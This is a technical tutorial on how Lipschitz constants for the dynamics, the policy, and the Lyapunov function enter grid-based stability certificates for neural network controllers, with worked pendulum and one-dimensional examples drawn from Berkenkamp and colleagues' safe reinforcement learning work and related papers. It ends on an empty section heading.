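# Lipschitz constants in Lyapunov certificates for neural network policies

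## Lyapunov functions, learned policies and Lipschitz constants

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a function of a system's state that is zero at a goal, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step the system takes. Finding one proves that the system settles at the goal, without the need to solve its equations of motion. The idea comes from the doctoral thesis of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov (1892), and for most of its history engineers applied it to controllers they had designed by hand. They now also apply it to trained neural networks, which are hard to analyze by hand, so a computer has to check the conditions. The computer can evaluate only finitely many of the system's infinitely many states. Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change between nearby inputs, allow the check to be extended from those states to the ones around them.

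### States, policies and steps

A state x is a list of numbers that, together with the action taken, determines what the system does next. For a rod on a motorised pivot, the state consists of the angle ψ from upright and the angular velocity. A policy π maps a state to an action u, here the motor's torque. The dynamics f map a state and an action to the state one time step later. Under the policy, the next state is f(x, π(x)), so the starting state determines all later states.

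Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, work with exactly this rod, the inverted pendulum. Its equation of motion is

m l² ψ̈ = m g l sin ψ − λ ψ̇ + u,

with mass m, length l, gravitational acceleration g and friction λ. The goal is to stand upright and still. Gravity pulls the rod away from the goal, and the motor has to win against it. For a rod of 1 kg and 1 m, gravity's torque at angle ψ is 9.81 sin ψ newton metres, so a motor that can deliver only 5 cannot hold the rod still beyond about 31 degrees. Berkenkamp and colleagues limit the torque on purpose, so that past some angle the rod falls whatever the policy does. The pendulum is still a standard test: *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) has one with these same values of mass and length, though with a motor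 strong enough (15 newton metres) to hold the rod at any angle.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons each. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). They train the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to lower a running cost. A low average cost does not guarantee anything about a particular starting state, so the Lyapunov function has to provide that guarantee.

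### The decrease condition

Energy is the oldest example of a Lyapunov function. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) starts with a pendulum that hangs freely and has friction b at its pivot. Its energy, measured from the lowest point, is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest and positive in every other state (counting a full turn as no change of angle). The energy changes at a rate of −b times the squared angular velocity. Since friction only removes energy, we can conclude that the pendulum comes to rest at the bottom without finding a formula for its motion.

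There is a catch at the turning points. When the pendulum stops for an instant at the end of a swing, the rate of change is zero although the pendulum is nowhere near its goal. Tedrake repairs the argument by noting that the pendulum cannot stay in such a state. A numerical check has more trouble with it, because it wants a strict fall everywhere except at the goal. Hence the decrease condition in its usual form for systems that move in steps:

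v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every state x in the region, other than the goal.

The region is normally a level set, the set of all states with v(x) ≤ c for some number c > 0. If the decrease condition holds throughout a level set, that set is a region of attraction, meaning that a system that starts in it stays in it and converges to the goal. Tedrake and the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) use "region of attraction" only for the set of all states that converge, so in their terms the level set is an inner approximation of the region of attraction.

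Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give a proof for continuous v and f. The state stays in the set because v starts at c or below and only falls. The next state must also lie in the domain where v and the condition make sense. A discrete-time system can jump over a boundary, so the proof fails if the level set extends outside the checked region. For convergence, suppose that v keeps falling but levels off above zero. The states then keep a minimum distance from the goal. On the closed, bounded set of states at that distance or more, the one-step decrease in v is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. Then v loses at least γ at every step and cannot level off, which is a contradiction, so its limit must be zero.

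Tedrake gives the one-dimensional example ẋ = −x + x³ with v = ½x². An Euler step of 0.1 takes x to 0.9x + 0.1x³. For x ≠ 0, the new state is closer to zero exactly when 0.9 + 0.1x² < 1, which means |x| < 1. The state does not change at |x| = 1 and diverges when |x| > 1. Every sublevel set {v ≤ c} with 0 < c < ½ is therefore a region of attraction.

The decrease margin, the amount by which v falls, varies a good deal inside that region. It is 0.018 at x = 0.5 and 0.0019 at x = 0.99, near the edge of the region. It also shrinks near the goal, to 0.00094 at x = 0.1 and 0.0000095 at x = 0.01. The margin would shrink near the goal in any example, because it is zero at the goal and v is continuous. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) gives this as the reason a neural network that approximates a Lyapunov function so easily loses the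 strict decrease.

Finding v is a separate problem. For a linear system, Bof and colleagues solve a matrix equation for a quadratic v. For a nonlinear system that converges exponentially fast, they show that the sum of squared distances from the goal over enough future steps is always a suitable v. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the cost that the policy will accumulate from x onwards. If that cost is a plain sum, v at the next state equals v(x) minus the cost of the present step, so v falls whenever that cost is positive. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later costs by a factor γ below 1 (unrelated to the γ of the proof), and then v is guaranteed to fall only where the present cost exceeds (1 − γ)v(x). A learned v is also an approximation, so it is only a candidate until the decrease condition has been checked.

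### Why a finite test proves nothing on its own

Suppose we evaluate the one-dimensional system at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and find that v decreases at all nine states. A different system could give the same nine results but stay at 0.55 when started there, never reaching the goal. No finite number of such tests can rule this out.

A limit on the rate of change rules this out. The test at 0.5 gave a next state of 0.4625, so for the system to stand still at 0.55, the next state would have to rise by 0.0875 while the state rises by 0.05, a slope of 1.75. The slope of the actual system is 0.9 + 0.3x², which never exceeds 1.2 between −1 and 1. The next state from 0.55 is therefore at most 0.4625 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.5225, so v falls at 0.55 too. The same calculation shows that v falls at every state from about 0.48 to 0.69, using only the test at 0.5.

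At 0.1 the margin is smaller, and one test covers only the states from about 0.096 to 0.149. The nine tests together do not cover the states between 0.15 and 0.19 or a region around the goal, even though the system behaves well in both.

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume the same limit, and argue that safe learning is impossible without an assumption like it. In a discontinuous system, a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour, and measurements at visited states give no information about unvisited ones.

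### The Lipschitz constant

The limit on the rate of change is the Lipschitz constant. For a function g it is the smallest number L with

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the domain.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values and the 2-norm is ordinary straight-line length, so the step (3, −4) has size 7 in the 1-norm and 5 in the 2-norm. A function's Lipschitz constant generally depends on the norm, so a proof must use one norm throughout, both for the constants and for the distances they multiply.

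A certificate needs Lipschitz constants for the Lyapunov function (L_v), the dynamics (L_f) and the policy (L_π). The dynamics take a state and an action as input, and in the 1-norm the distance between two such pairs is the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. This makes the 1-norm convenient for chaining the constants together, and Berkenkamp and colleagues use it.

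A Lipschitz constant can be global, holding on the whole domain, or local, holding only on a stated part of it. The function ½x² has no Lipschitz constant on the full number line because its slope grows without bound. On the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 1, and on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 it is 0.1. The constant of a bowl-shaped Lyapunov function therefore depends heavily on the region, and close to the goal, where the margin is small, the local constant is also small.

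The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with one output is the largest size of its gradient (the list of its slopes along each input). Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state this for the 2-norm on convex domains, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Boxes are convex, but a level set may not be. For the 1-norm, the relevant size of the gradient is its largest absolute entry, because a step of total size 1 changes the output most when it moves only along the steepest input.

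### When the dynamics are unknown

All this requires evaluating f. Often part of f is unknown, and Berkenkamp and colleagues then write f as a known model h plus an unknown error, which they describe with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs as jointly normal random variables. Its kernel k gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, which is typically larger the closer the inputs are. Each measurement moves the prediction at nearby inputs towards the measured value and lowers the uncertainty there. Suppose the variance before any data is 1, the measurement noise has variance 0.01, and a single measurement shows an error of y. At the measured input, the model predicts 0.99y with a standard deviation of about 0.1. At an input whose kernel value with the measured one is 0.8, it predicts 0.79y with a standard deviation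 of 0.6, and at an input with kernel value 0 the measurement changes nothing. The interval at each input extends β standard deviations either side of the prediction. Under assumptions on the smoothness of the error and on the noise, Berkenkamp and colleagues can choose β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie in the intervals at every input at once. Their learning algorithm uses these intervals where it would otherwise need f.

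### A network small enough to solve by hand

For a neural network the constant is harder to come by. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, illustrate their bounds on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = A2 ReLU(A1 x), with A1 = [[4, −1], [−1, 1]] and A2 = [1, 2].

The network computes y = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 2 max(0, −x₁ + x₂). Each neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise, so the two neurons divide the plane into four regions. Within each region the network is linear and its gradient is constant.

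| Neurons on | Where | Gradient | Constant, 1-norm | Constant, 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first only | x₂ below both x₁ and 4x₁ | (4, −1) | 4 | √17 = 4.12 |
| second only | x₂ above both x₁ and 4x₁ | (−2, 2) | 2 | √8 = 2.83 |
| both | x₂ between x₁ and 4x₁, x₁ positive | (2, 1) | 2 | √5 = 2.24 |
| neither | x₂ between 4x₁ and x₁, x₁ negative | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The gradient jumps at the borders between the regions. Luo and colleagues extend the rule to such functions by taking the largest size among all gradients that occur and their limits at the borders. The true global constant of this network is therefore 4 in the 1-norm and 4.12 in the 2-norm. The two constants are not interchangeable, even though they are close here. A step of length 1 in the 2-norm in the direction (4, −1) changes the output by 4.12, more than a constant of 4 would allow.

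Local constants can be much smaller. Both neurons are on throughout the box that extends 0.3 in each direction from the point (1, 2), so the constants on that box are 2 and 2.24. If a box straddles a border, each constant is the larger of its values on the two sides.

Listing the cases works here because there are only four. A policy with 64 hidden neurons, like the pendulum policy, has up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, and Badings and colleagues note that exact computation is intractable for large networks. In practice, one of two substitutes is used instead of the true constant. The first is an upper bound, a number proved to be at least as large as the constant. For the example network in the 1-norm, 4 and 50 are both upper bounds, and both are safe in a proof. But using 50 makes the allowance for unchecked states more than twelve times as large as necessary, so the check may fail for a policy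 that converges from every starting state.

A sampled estimate is computed from finitely many evaluations, for instance as the largest ratio of output change to input change among pairs of sampled points. No such ratio can exceed the true constant, but all of them may fall short of it. Samples from the box around (1, 2) never give more than 2, half the global value, and do not reveal the region where the slope is 4. Luo and colleagues describe a search for twice-differentiable networks in which an optimiser moves the input towards larger gradients. ReLU networks are not twice differentiable, and on the example network the size of the gradient is constant within each region, so an optimiser that starts in the box cannot improve its estimate and stays at 2.24. If the decrease check uses an estimate below the true constant, the allowance is too small, and the check can succeed even though v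 rises somewhere between the tested states.

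## How a finite grid proves decrease everywhere

In the one-dimensional example, a bound on one slope extended the result of a test at 0.5 to nearby states. With a learned policy, the next state depends on the current state both directly and through the policy's action, and part of f may be unknown. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a theorem that handles both complications with a single inequality at each point of a finite grid.

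### What the theorem assumes

The dynamics and the policy must be Lipschitz continuous in the 1-norm, with constants L_f and L_π that the user knows or can bound from above. Training changes the policy, so Berkenkamp and colleagues allow only policies whose constant is at most L_π.

The model of the dynamics must be well calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its intervals contain the true next state at all inputs and all stages of learning at once. The true next state then lies within βσ(x, u) of the predicted next state μ(x, u) in the 1-norm, where σ(x, u) is the sum of the standard deviations of the state's coordinates. Because the guarantee covers all inputs at once, the chance of an error is at most δ, however many grid points the check uses.

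The theorem takes the Lyapunov function v as given, with Lipschitz constant L_v on the region of interest. A badly chosen v makes the test fail but cannot produce a false proof.

The grid is a finite set of states such that every state in the region is within 1-norm distance τ of a grid point.

The code library *safe learning* (2017), which Berkenkamp and colleagues published with their paper, includes a one-dimensional system small enough to work through by hand. The next state is 1.2x + u, so without control the state grows by 20 percent per step. The Lyapunov function is v(x) = |x|. The policy π(x) = −0.8x is close to the optimal linear policy for the example's cost function. If we ignore the example's limit on the size of u, this policy makes the next state 0.4x, so the system converges from every starting state. The Lipschitz constants are L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.8.

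### The test at one grid point

The true next state is uncertain, so the test uses the highest value that v could take there:

U(x) = v(μ(x, π(x))) + L_v β σ(x, π(x)).

The next state lies within βσ of the prediction, and v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, so v at the true next state cannot exceed U(x). Each new measurement gives a new bound, and Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the lowest one so far. A grid point x passes if

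U(x) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, where L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

If every grid point in a level set passes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the decrease condition holds throughout the level set, and the level set is a region of attraction.

In the example, L_Δv is 1 × 1.2 × 1.8 + 1 = 3.16. On a grid with points 0.02 apart, τ is 0.01 and the allowance L_Δv τ is 0.0316. If we know f exactly, v falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at the grid point 0.5. The margin of 0.3 is well above the allowance, so the point passes. If a model predicts the same next state with βσ = 0.1, U rises to 0.3 and the margin shrinks to 0.2. The point still passes, and would until βσ reached about 0.268. The margin therefore has to cover both uncertainty about the dynamics and the distance between grid points.

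### Why the test is enough

Let x be any state in the level set and x′ its nearest grid point, at most τ away. Write f(x) for the next state under the policy. The change in v at x splits into three differences:

v(f(x)) − v(x) = [v(f(x′)) − v(x′)] + [v(f(x)) − v(f(x′))] + [v(x′) − v(x)].

The first bracket is the change in v at the grid point, and the test guarantees that it is below −L_Δv τ.

The second bracket is the difference in v between the two next states. Moving from x′ to x changes the state by at most τ and the action by at most L_π τ, so the input of the dynamics changes by at most (1 + L_π)τ in the 1-norm. The next state then changes by at most L_f (1 + L_π)τ, and v at the next state by at most L_v L_f (1 + L_π)τ.

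The third bracket compares v at the two starting states and is at most L_v τ. Together, the second and third brackets add at most L_Δv τ. Since the first bracket is below −L_Δv τ, the sum is negative, and v decreases at x. The table shows how much each effect contributes in the example.

| What changes between x′ and x | Constants | Share of the allowance at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The next state, because the state differs | L_v L_f | 0.0120 |
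| The next state, because the action differs | L_v L_f L_π | 0.0096 |
| v at the starting state | L_v | 0.0100 |

For a neural network policy, the middle row usually matters most, because L_π can be large and L_v and L_f both multiply it. L_v appears in every row, so multiplying v by ten increases both the margins and the allowance tenfold and doesn't affect whether the check passes. The result depends on how steep v is relative to how fast it decreases.

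The allowance is also larger than necessary. In the example v changes by exactly −0.6|x| per step, so the true Lipschitz constant of that change is 0.6, about a fifth of 3.16. The bound is loose because the proof adds effects that partly cancel. When x grows by 0.01, the dynamics push the next state up by 0.012 and the policy pulls it down by 0.008, but the formula adds the second effect to the first. A stabilising policy works by this kind of cancellation, yet any reaction to the state raises the bound. The Lyapunov class in safe_learning reduces the excess because, according to its documentation, it expects one constant for the whole closed loop, policy included. Here that constant is 0.4, which replaces L_f (L_π + 1) = 2.16 and lowers L_Δv to 1.4.

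### Two places where the test needs help

Because the margin shrinks to zero at the goal, the grid points close to it never pass. In the example the margin is 0.6|x|, which exceeds the allowance of 0.0316 only for |x| above 0.053. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that an initial policy is stable in a small set around the goal. The Lyapunov class takes this set as an input, and two one-dimensional examples in the library use |x| < 0.2 and |x| < 0.05. The grid test gives no evidence about states inside the set. The assumption applies to a particular policy, so whoever retrains the policy has to establish stability near the goal again, for instance by a linear analysis.

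The other difficulty is at the edge of the level set. The theorem requires the test only at grid points inside the level set, but the proof uses the grid point nearest to x, which may lie just outside. Suppose that v is |x|, the grid points are 0.02 apart, the level set is |x| ≤ 0.995 and the closed-loop constant is 6. The allowance is then (6 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.07. The last grid point inside the set is 0.98. If its next state is 0.909, the margin is 0.071 and it passes. The state 0.995 is closer to the grid point 1.00, which is untested. It is 0.015 from 0.98, so its next state can be as high as 0.909 + 6 × 0.015 = 0.999. In that case v rises and the system leaves the set, even though every grid point inside the set passed.

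One easy way to close the gap is to test every grid point whose surrounding cell touches the level set, including points outside it. Another is to test the grid points with v ≤ c and claim only the smaller level set v ≤ c − L_v τ. Any state in the smaller set has a nearest grid point with v at most c, so the test covers it. Here, this lowers the claimed level from 0.995 to 0.985.

### Constants that are too high or too low

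If the Lipschitz constant used in the check is larger than the true one, some grid points fail even though v decreases around them, but the proof still holds for the points that pass. If the constant is smaller than the true one, the two brackets may add more than L_Δv τ, so passing the check no longer proves that v decreases around a grid point.

Comparing the policy −0.8x with a copy that has a narrow spike shows both effects. The system, the grid and τ = 0.01 on the interval from −1 to 1 are unchanged, and |x| < 0.05 is assumed safe in advance. Between the grid points 0.50 and 0.52, the copy's action rises from −0.400 to −0.102 at 0.51 and drops back to −0.416. Three extra ReLU neurons can produce this spike. The copy's true L_π is 31.4, the spike's steepest slope. At 0.51 the copy's next state is 1.2 × 0.51 − 0.102 = 0.51, so a system that starts there never moves.

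| Policy | True L_π | L_π in the test | Allowance | Grid points that pass | Certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8x | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.032 | \|x\| ≥ 0.06 | whole interval |
| −0.8x | 0.8 | 10 | 0.142 | \|x\| ≥ 0.24 | nothing new |
| −0.8x | 0.8 | 50 | 0.622 | none | nothing new |
| with spike | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.399 | \|x\| ≥ 0.68 | nothing new |
| with spike | 31.4 | 0.8 | 0.032 | \|x\| ≥ 0.06 | whole interval, wrongly |

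With L_π = 10 most of the grid still passes, but the certificate gains nothing, because every level set larger than the initial one contains the failing points between 0.06 and 0.22. An overestimate can therefore abruptly shrink the certified region from the whole interval to nothing. The usual remedy is a finer grid. *inverted pendulum*, an older notebook by the same group, lists a less conservative Lipschitz constant as one way to speed up its slow computation, because it allows a coarser grid.

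The test output is the same in the first and last rows. Every number computed on the grid is the same for both policies, so only the Lipschitz constant can distinguish them. Running the check again would not reveal the mistake, but a simulation that happened to start at 0.51 would.

An underestimate of L_π does not always lead to a false claim. With L_π = 0.5, the policy −0.8x also passes on the whole interval, and the conclusion is true, but the theorem no longer supports it. The slack from the cancelling effects often hides such errors until a policy has a steep part in the wrong place. The constant 3.16 is five times what the example needs, so a user could set L_π = 0 and still have a large enough allowance for this policy.

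### Learning the dynamics without leaving the region

The same constants govern which experiments a learner may run. Berkenkamp and colleagues alternate between certifying a policy and collecting data. In each round, their algorithm

1. trains the policy to lower its expected cost, with a penalty where the decrease test fails,
2. finds the largest c for which every grid point with v ≤ c passes,
3. lists the state-action pairs that are safe to try,
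4. uses the certified policy to drive the system to the safe pair whose outcome is most uncertain, tries the action there and adds the measurement to the Gaussian process.

An exploratory action does not have to lower v as long as it leads to a state inside the level set, because the certified policy can bring the system back from any state there.

In the theoretical version of the algorithm, the list of safe pairs grows outwards from pairs already on it. Let z be a safe pair and U(z) the upper bound on v at the state that follows it. A new pair z′, with its state in the level set, joins the list if

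U(z) + L_v L_f ‖z − z′‖ ≤ c.

L_π does not appear, because the learner picks the action itself. Suppose that in the example c = 1 and the learner knows only that the action −0.72 takes the state 0.9 to 0.36. With L_f = 1.2 it may change the action by up to (1 − 0.36)/1.2 = 0.53, so it may try anything from −1.25 to −0.19 at that state. The true upper limit is −0.08, since 1.08 − 0.08 = 1, so the rule is somewhat cautious. With a tenfold overestimate, L_f = 12, it may try only actions from −0.77 to −0.67, and learning is slow. With an underestimate of 0.5, the rule would allow the action 0.5, which takes the system to 1.58, far outside the region. A constant that is too low produces a false statement about the system during verification and can make the pendulum fall during exploration.

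Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the level sets are regions of attraction and every pair on the list leads back into one of them. They also show that, after enough measurements, the list includes every pair reachable by such steps when the dynamics are known only up to an error ε.

The practical version drops the step from z to z′. The Gaussian process gives an upper bound U for every pair, so a pair is safe if its own U is at most c. The library's one-dimensional example does the same. It adds L_v times the uncertainty to v at the predicted next state and compares the sum with the largest certified level. Exploration then no longer uses L_f, although the decrease test still does. This version is safe wherever the model's intervals are valid, and it usually allows larger steps because the intervals tend to be tighter than bounds based on a worst-case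 slope.

### The pendulum experiment

The test case is a simulated pendulum with limited torque. In the library's version, the rod is 0.5 m long and weighs 0.15 kg, and the motor can hold it up to 30 degrees from upright. The learner starts with a linear approximation that wrongly assumes the rod weighs 0.1 kg and has no friction. The optimal policy for this model pushes too weakly and stabilizes the true pendulum only in a small region around upright. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this region as the initial safe set and train the ReLU network policy from there. The policy's accumulated cost serves as v, and they store it as a piecewise-linear function on a triangulated grid.

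After 50 measurements, the certified region is much larger than the initial one and lies inside the true region of attraction, which is known from the simulation. The new policy also controls the pendulum far better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. These results are good evidence that the method works on a system with two state variables. They are weaker than a proof by the theorem, because the experiment departs from the theorem's conditions in several ways.

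Berkenkamp and colleagues compute a conservative bound on L_π from the network's layers. This bound cannot be lower than the true constant, so the proof stays valid. The resulting allowance may be much too large, but they can tolerate that with two state variables and a fine grid.

They replace the global L_v by local constants, and report that this greatly speeds up exploration without affecting the guarantee. With a piecewise-linear v, a local constant is easy to find, because the slope is the same throughout each triangle. The guarantee is unaffected as long as each constant is taken over the right region. The third bracket of the proof uses the slope of v near x, the second uses the slope near the next state, and U(x) uses the slope over the whole interval around the predicted next state. These slopes can differ a good deal. For v = x₁² + 100x₂², the 1-norm constant near the state (1,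 0) is about 2. If the next state is (0, 0.09), v has fallen from 1 to 0.81, but the constant there is about 18. In the library's documentation, a local constant belongs to one grid point and holds within τ of it. Such a constant covers the third bracket, but a user who also relies on it for the second has to show that v is no steeper around the next state.

The choice of β weakens the guarantee more. The theoretical value is large, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fix β at 2 to learn from less data. They point out that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but no longer at all states jointly. A normal variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95 percent of the time, but the chance that 14 independent ones all do is only about one half. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the pendulum's joint probability is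 not the product over the millions of grid points in the library's version, but β = 2 gives no useful lower bound on it. The grid argument remains exact in this experiment, but the decrease condition is no longer guaranteed to hold at all states jointly with probability 1 − δ.

The shape of v also limits the result. The test can only certify level sets, so if those of v are round and the true region of attraction is long and narrow, the largest level set that fits inside leaves out most of the region. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, train a neural network as the Lyapunov function and adapt it to the shape of the largest safe region, again on a simulated pendulum. For a grid check, this shifts some of the difficulty to L_v, which must now also be computed for a neural network and which multiplies the whole allowance. A better-fitting v helps only if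 its margins grow by a larger factor than L_v.

### The constants in the published code

The Lyapunov class multiplies the Lipschitz constants the user supplies without computing or checking them. For example, one of the library's automatic tests uses v = x² on the interval from −1 to 1 with a next state of 0.9x. The true constants are 2 and 0.9, but the test supplies 0.3 and 0.4. This is harmless in the test, which only checks the program's logic, but the program would accept the same numbers in an application.

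Some of the example notebooks also contain hard-coded constants. In the notebook that estimates a one-dimensional region of attraction, the known part of the dynamics is 0.25x and a Gaussian process models the rest. The notebook passes 0.25 to the check as the Lipschitz constant, which does not account for the unknown part. A commented-out formula just above that line adds a term for the unknown part, and an older notebook, *1d example*, still uses this formula. With β = 2 and the newer notebook's settings, the formula gives 1.05, which would raise the allowance from 1.25τ to 2.05τ.

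The hand-set constant of 0.25 is too low for most systems drawn from the notebook's own model. In that model, the slope of the dynamics at the goal is normally distributed with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.4. The slope lies between −0.25 and 0.25 in only about 39 percent of cases, so in the other 61 percent its magnitude at that one point already exceeds the constant.

The notebook with the system 1.2x + u uses 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 as the closed-loop Lipschitz constant. This is high enough for any policy with slopes between −2.5 and 0.1, including −0.8x. But the notebook optimises the policy over a table of actions, where the action can jump between neighbouring entries, and the constant doesn't account for these jumps. The notebook's choice of τ partly offsets this, because it is the full spacing between grid points, twice the true radius.

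For the pendulum, the library uses 2001 × 1501 grid points, about three million, and sets τ to the smallest spacing, 0.002. With equal spacing in both directions, this is exactly the grid radius in the 1-norm, because the middle of a grid cell is 0.001 away from the nearest point in each coordinate. The code that builds the pendulum's model also sets the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to 1, which would be slightly too low as a closed-loop constant. If two pendulums have the same angular velocity but different angles, the difference in angle hardly changes over a short time step, while a policy that pushes both back towards upright gives them different angular velocities. The 1-norm distance between them therefore grows, so the constant has to be above 1.

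## How the constants set the size of the grid

A grid point passes the check when its decrease margin exceeds L_Δv τ, so the grid radius τ must be smaller than the margin divided by L_Δv. This rule gives the number of grid points before anyone runs the check. The examples in this section use invented numbers, except where a named paper supplies them.

### From constants to a number of points

An example system has two state variables, each between −1 and 1, with L_v = 2, L_f = 1.1 and a margin of at least 0.05 everywhere outside a small region around the goal. Each grid point is the center of a square cell. With d state variables, the corners are the farthest states from the center in the 1-norm, at a distance of d half-widths. The half-width can therefore be at most τ/d, which is how Badings and colleagues define their cells. At that half-width, a side of length 2 holds d/τ cells, so the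 whole grid has (d/τ)^d points.

With L_π = 10, L_Δv is 2 × 1.1 × 11 + 2 = 26.2. The radius must be below 0.05/26.2 = 0.0019, so the grid needs more than 1048 points per side. The table repeats the calculation for two smaller policy constants, and for a system with six state variables and otherwise the same numbers.

| L_π | L_Δv | Largest τ | Points, two variables | Points, six variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
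| 10 | 26.2 | 0.0019 | just over 1048² (1.1 million) | 9.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 | 13 | 0.0038 | just over 520² (270,000) | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2 | 8.6 | 0.0058 | just over 344² (118,000) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

In two dimensions, a loose bound on L_π is at most a minor inconvenience. If the true constant is 2 and the user can only prove a bound of 10, the check takes nine times as many evaluations, but a million evaluations of a small network take little compute. In six dimensions, the first grid is about 67 times the size of the second and 800 times the size of the third. A computer that checks a billion points per second would take about 30,000 years to finish the first and 38 years to finish the third.

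The dimension also enters through the base, since the number of points per side is d/τ rather than 1/τ. A cube of half-width τ/d fills only half of the set of states within 1-norm distance τ of its centre in two dimensions, and about 1/65 of it in six. In six dimensions, most of the region that a grid point could certify therefore overlaps with those of its neighbours. Cubes remain the usual choice because they are easy to list and to split.

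### Splitting the constant of the dynamics

The factor L_f (L_π + 1) uses the same constant for changes in the action as for changes in the state, although an action change often has less effect on the next state. Suppose that in the example a unit change in the state moves the next state by up to 1.1, but a unit change in the action moves it by only 0.1. In the 1-norm, L_f is the larger of these two numbers, 1.1.

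Badings and colleagues bound the change in the state with the action held fixed, then the change in the action with the state held fixed, and add the two effects. The closed loop then has the bound L_f,x + L_f,u L_π instead of L_f (L_π + 1), where L_f,x and L_f,u are the Lipschitz constants of f in the state and the action. For L_π = 10 this gives L_Δv = 2 × (1.1 + 0.1 × 10) + 2 = 6.2, and for L_π = 4 it gives 5.0. The grid for L_π = 10 shrinks from just over 1048² points to just over 248². Without the split, lowering L_π from 10 to 2 only reduced the grid to 344² points, and proving that L_π is 2 instead of 10 is usually much harder than finding a second bound on the derivatives of f.

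After the split, changing the policy can reduce L_Δv only a little further, since even a policy that ignores the state (L_π = 0) would leave it at 4.2. In six dimensions, though, reducing L_Δv from 6.2 to 5.0 still removes almost three quarters of the grid points.

The split also removes an unwanted dependence on the units of the action. If the user measures the action in units ten times as large, L_π drops from 10 to 1 and the action part, L_f,u, rises from 0.1 to 1. L_f is still 1.1, so the result of the unsplit formula falls from 26.2 to 6.4 for the same physical system. The split formula gives 6.2 in either case, because it depends on L_f,u and L_π only through their product. Badings and colleagues use the split in every variant of their verifier, including the baseline, so their experiments do not measure how much it contributes.

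### Loose even when every constant is exact

The grid bound is loose even if there is no policy and we know every constant exactly. Let the next state be (1 − ε)x for a small ε, and let v = |x|. Then v changes by −ε|x| each step, and this change has Lipschitz constant ε. But the dynamics have constant 1 − ε and v has constant 1, so the combined bound is 1 × (1 − ε) + 1 = 2 − ε.

For ε = 0.01, the true constant is 0.01 and the combined bound is 1.99. The bound is larger because it adds the changes in v at the present and next states, which are almost equal, instead of subtracting them. To certify decrease on the interval from −1 to 1, excluding states within 0.1 of the goal, the margin of 0.001 at x = 0.1 must exceed 1.99τ. This requires a grid of just over 1,990 points, compared with just over ten for the true constant.

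### The length of a time step

A short time step produces a small ε, like the one in this example. If the system obeys ẋ = −x and we simulate it with Euler steps of length h, the next state is (1 − h)x, so ε = h.

In general an Euler step has the form x + hF(x, u), where F is the rate of change of the state. In one step v falls by roughly h times the rate at which it falls along the motion, so the margin is proportional to h. The state part of L_f is at most 1 + ha and the action part at most hb, where a and b are the Lipschitz constants of F in the state and the action. Hence

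L_Δv = L_v (2 + h(a + b L_π)),

which approaches 2L_v as h shrinks and never drops below it. The grid radius therefore has to shrink in proportion to h, and the number of points grows as h^(−d).

The constants 1.1 and 0.1 from the split correspond to h = 0.1 with a = b = 1. If we cut the time step to 0.01, L_Δv falls from 6.2 to 4.22, but the margin falls from 0.05 to about 0.005. The grid grows from 248 points per side to 1688, or 46 times as many in total, even though the controller is no worse. In the example with v = |x|, the true constant of the change in v is h, which shrinks with the margin, so the time step would not affect a check that used it.

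The effect is strong in the three-variable system that Bobiti and Lazar (2016) analyse in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*. They discretise it using Euler's method with a time step of h = 0.1. Near the goal, the squared length of the first two state variables falls by 18 percent per step. With h = 0.01, it would fall by 2 percent per step.

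One remedy, used by Bobiti and Lazar, is to check whether v is lower after M steps than at the present state, and to increase M until the check succeeds. In between, v may rise. Let w be the sum of v over the present state and the next M − 1 states. One step later, the sum has lost its first term and gained the value of v after M steps, so w falls by exactly the amount that v falls over M steps. This makes w a Lyapunov function, and the certified region is a level set of w.

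In the example with ε = 0.01, v falls by 9.6 percent over ten steps and the combined bound is 1.90, so the grid needs 200 points instead of 1,990. Each point now needs ten steps of simulation, so this saves no work in one dimension. For the same system with two state variables and v = |x₁| + |x₂|, the work drops from 16 million steps to 1.6 million, and the saving grows with each further dimension. The saving requires a good bound on the M-step map, however. In the earlier example the closed loop has the bound 1.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.1, and its tenth power is about 1,670. Bobiti and Lazar avoid the product by bounding the derivatives of the whole M-step expression cell by cell, and in their examples M is between 2 and 4.

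### A limit that no choice of v removes

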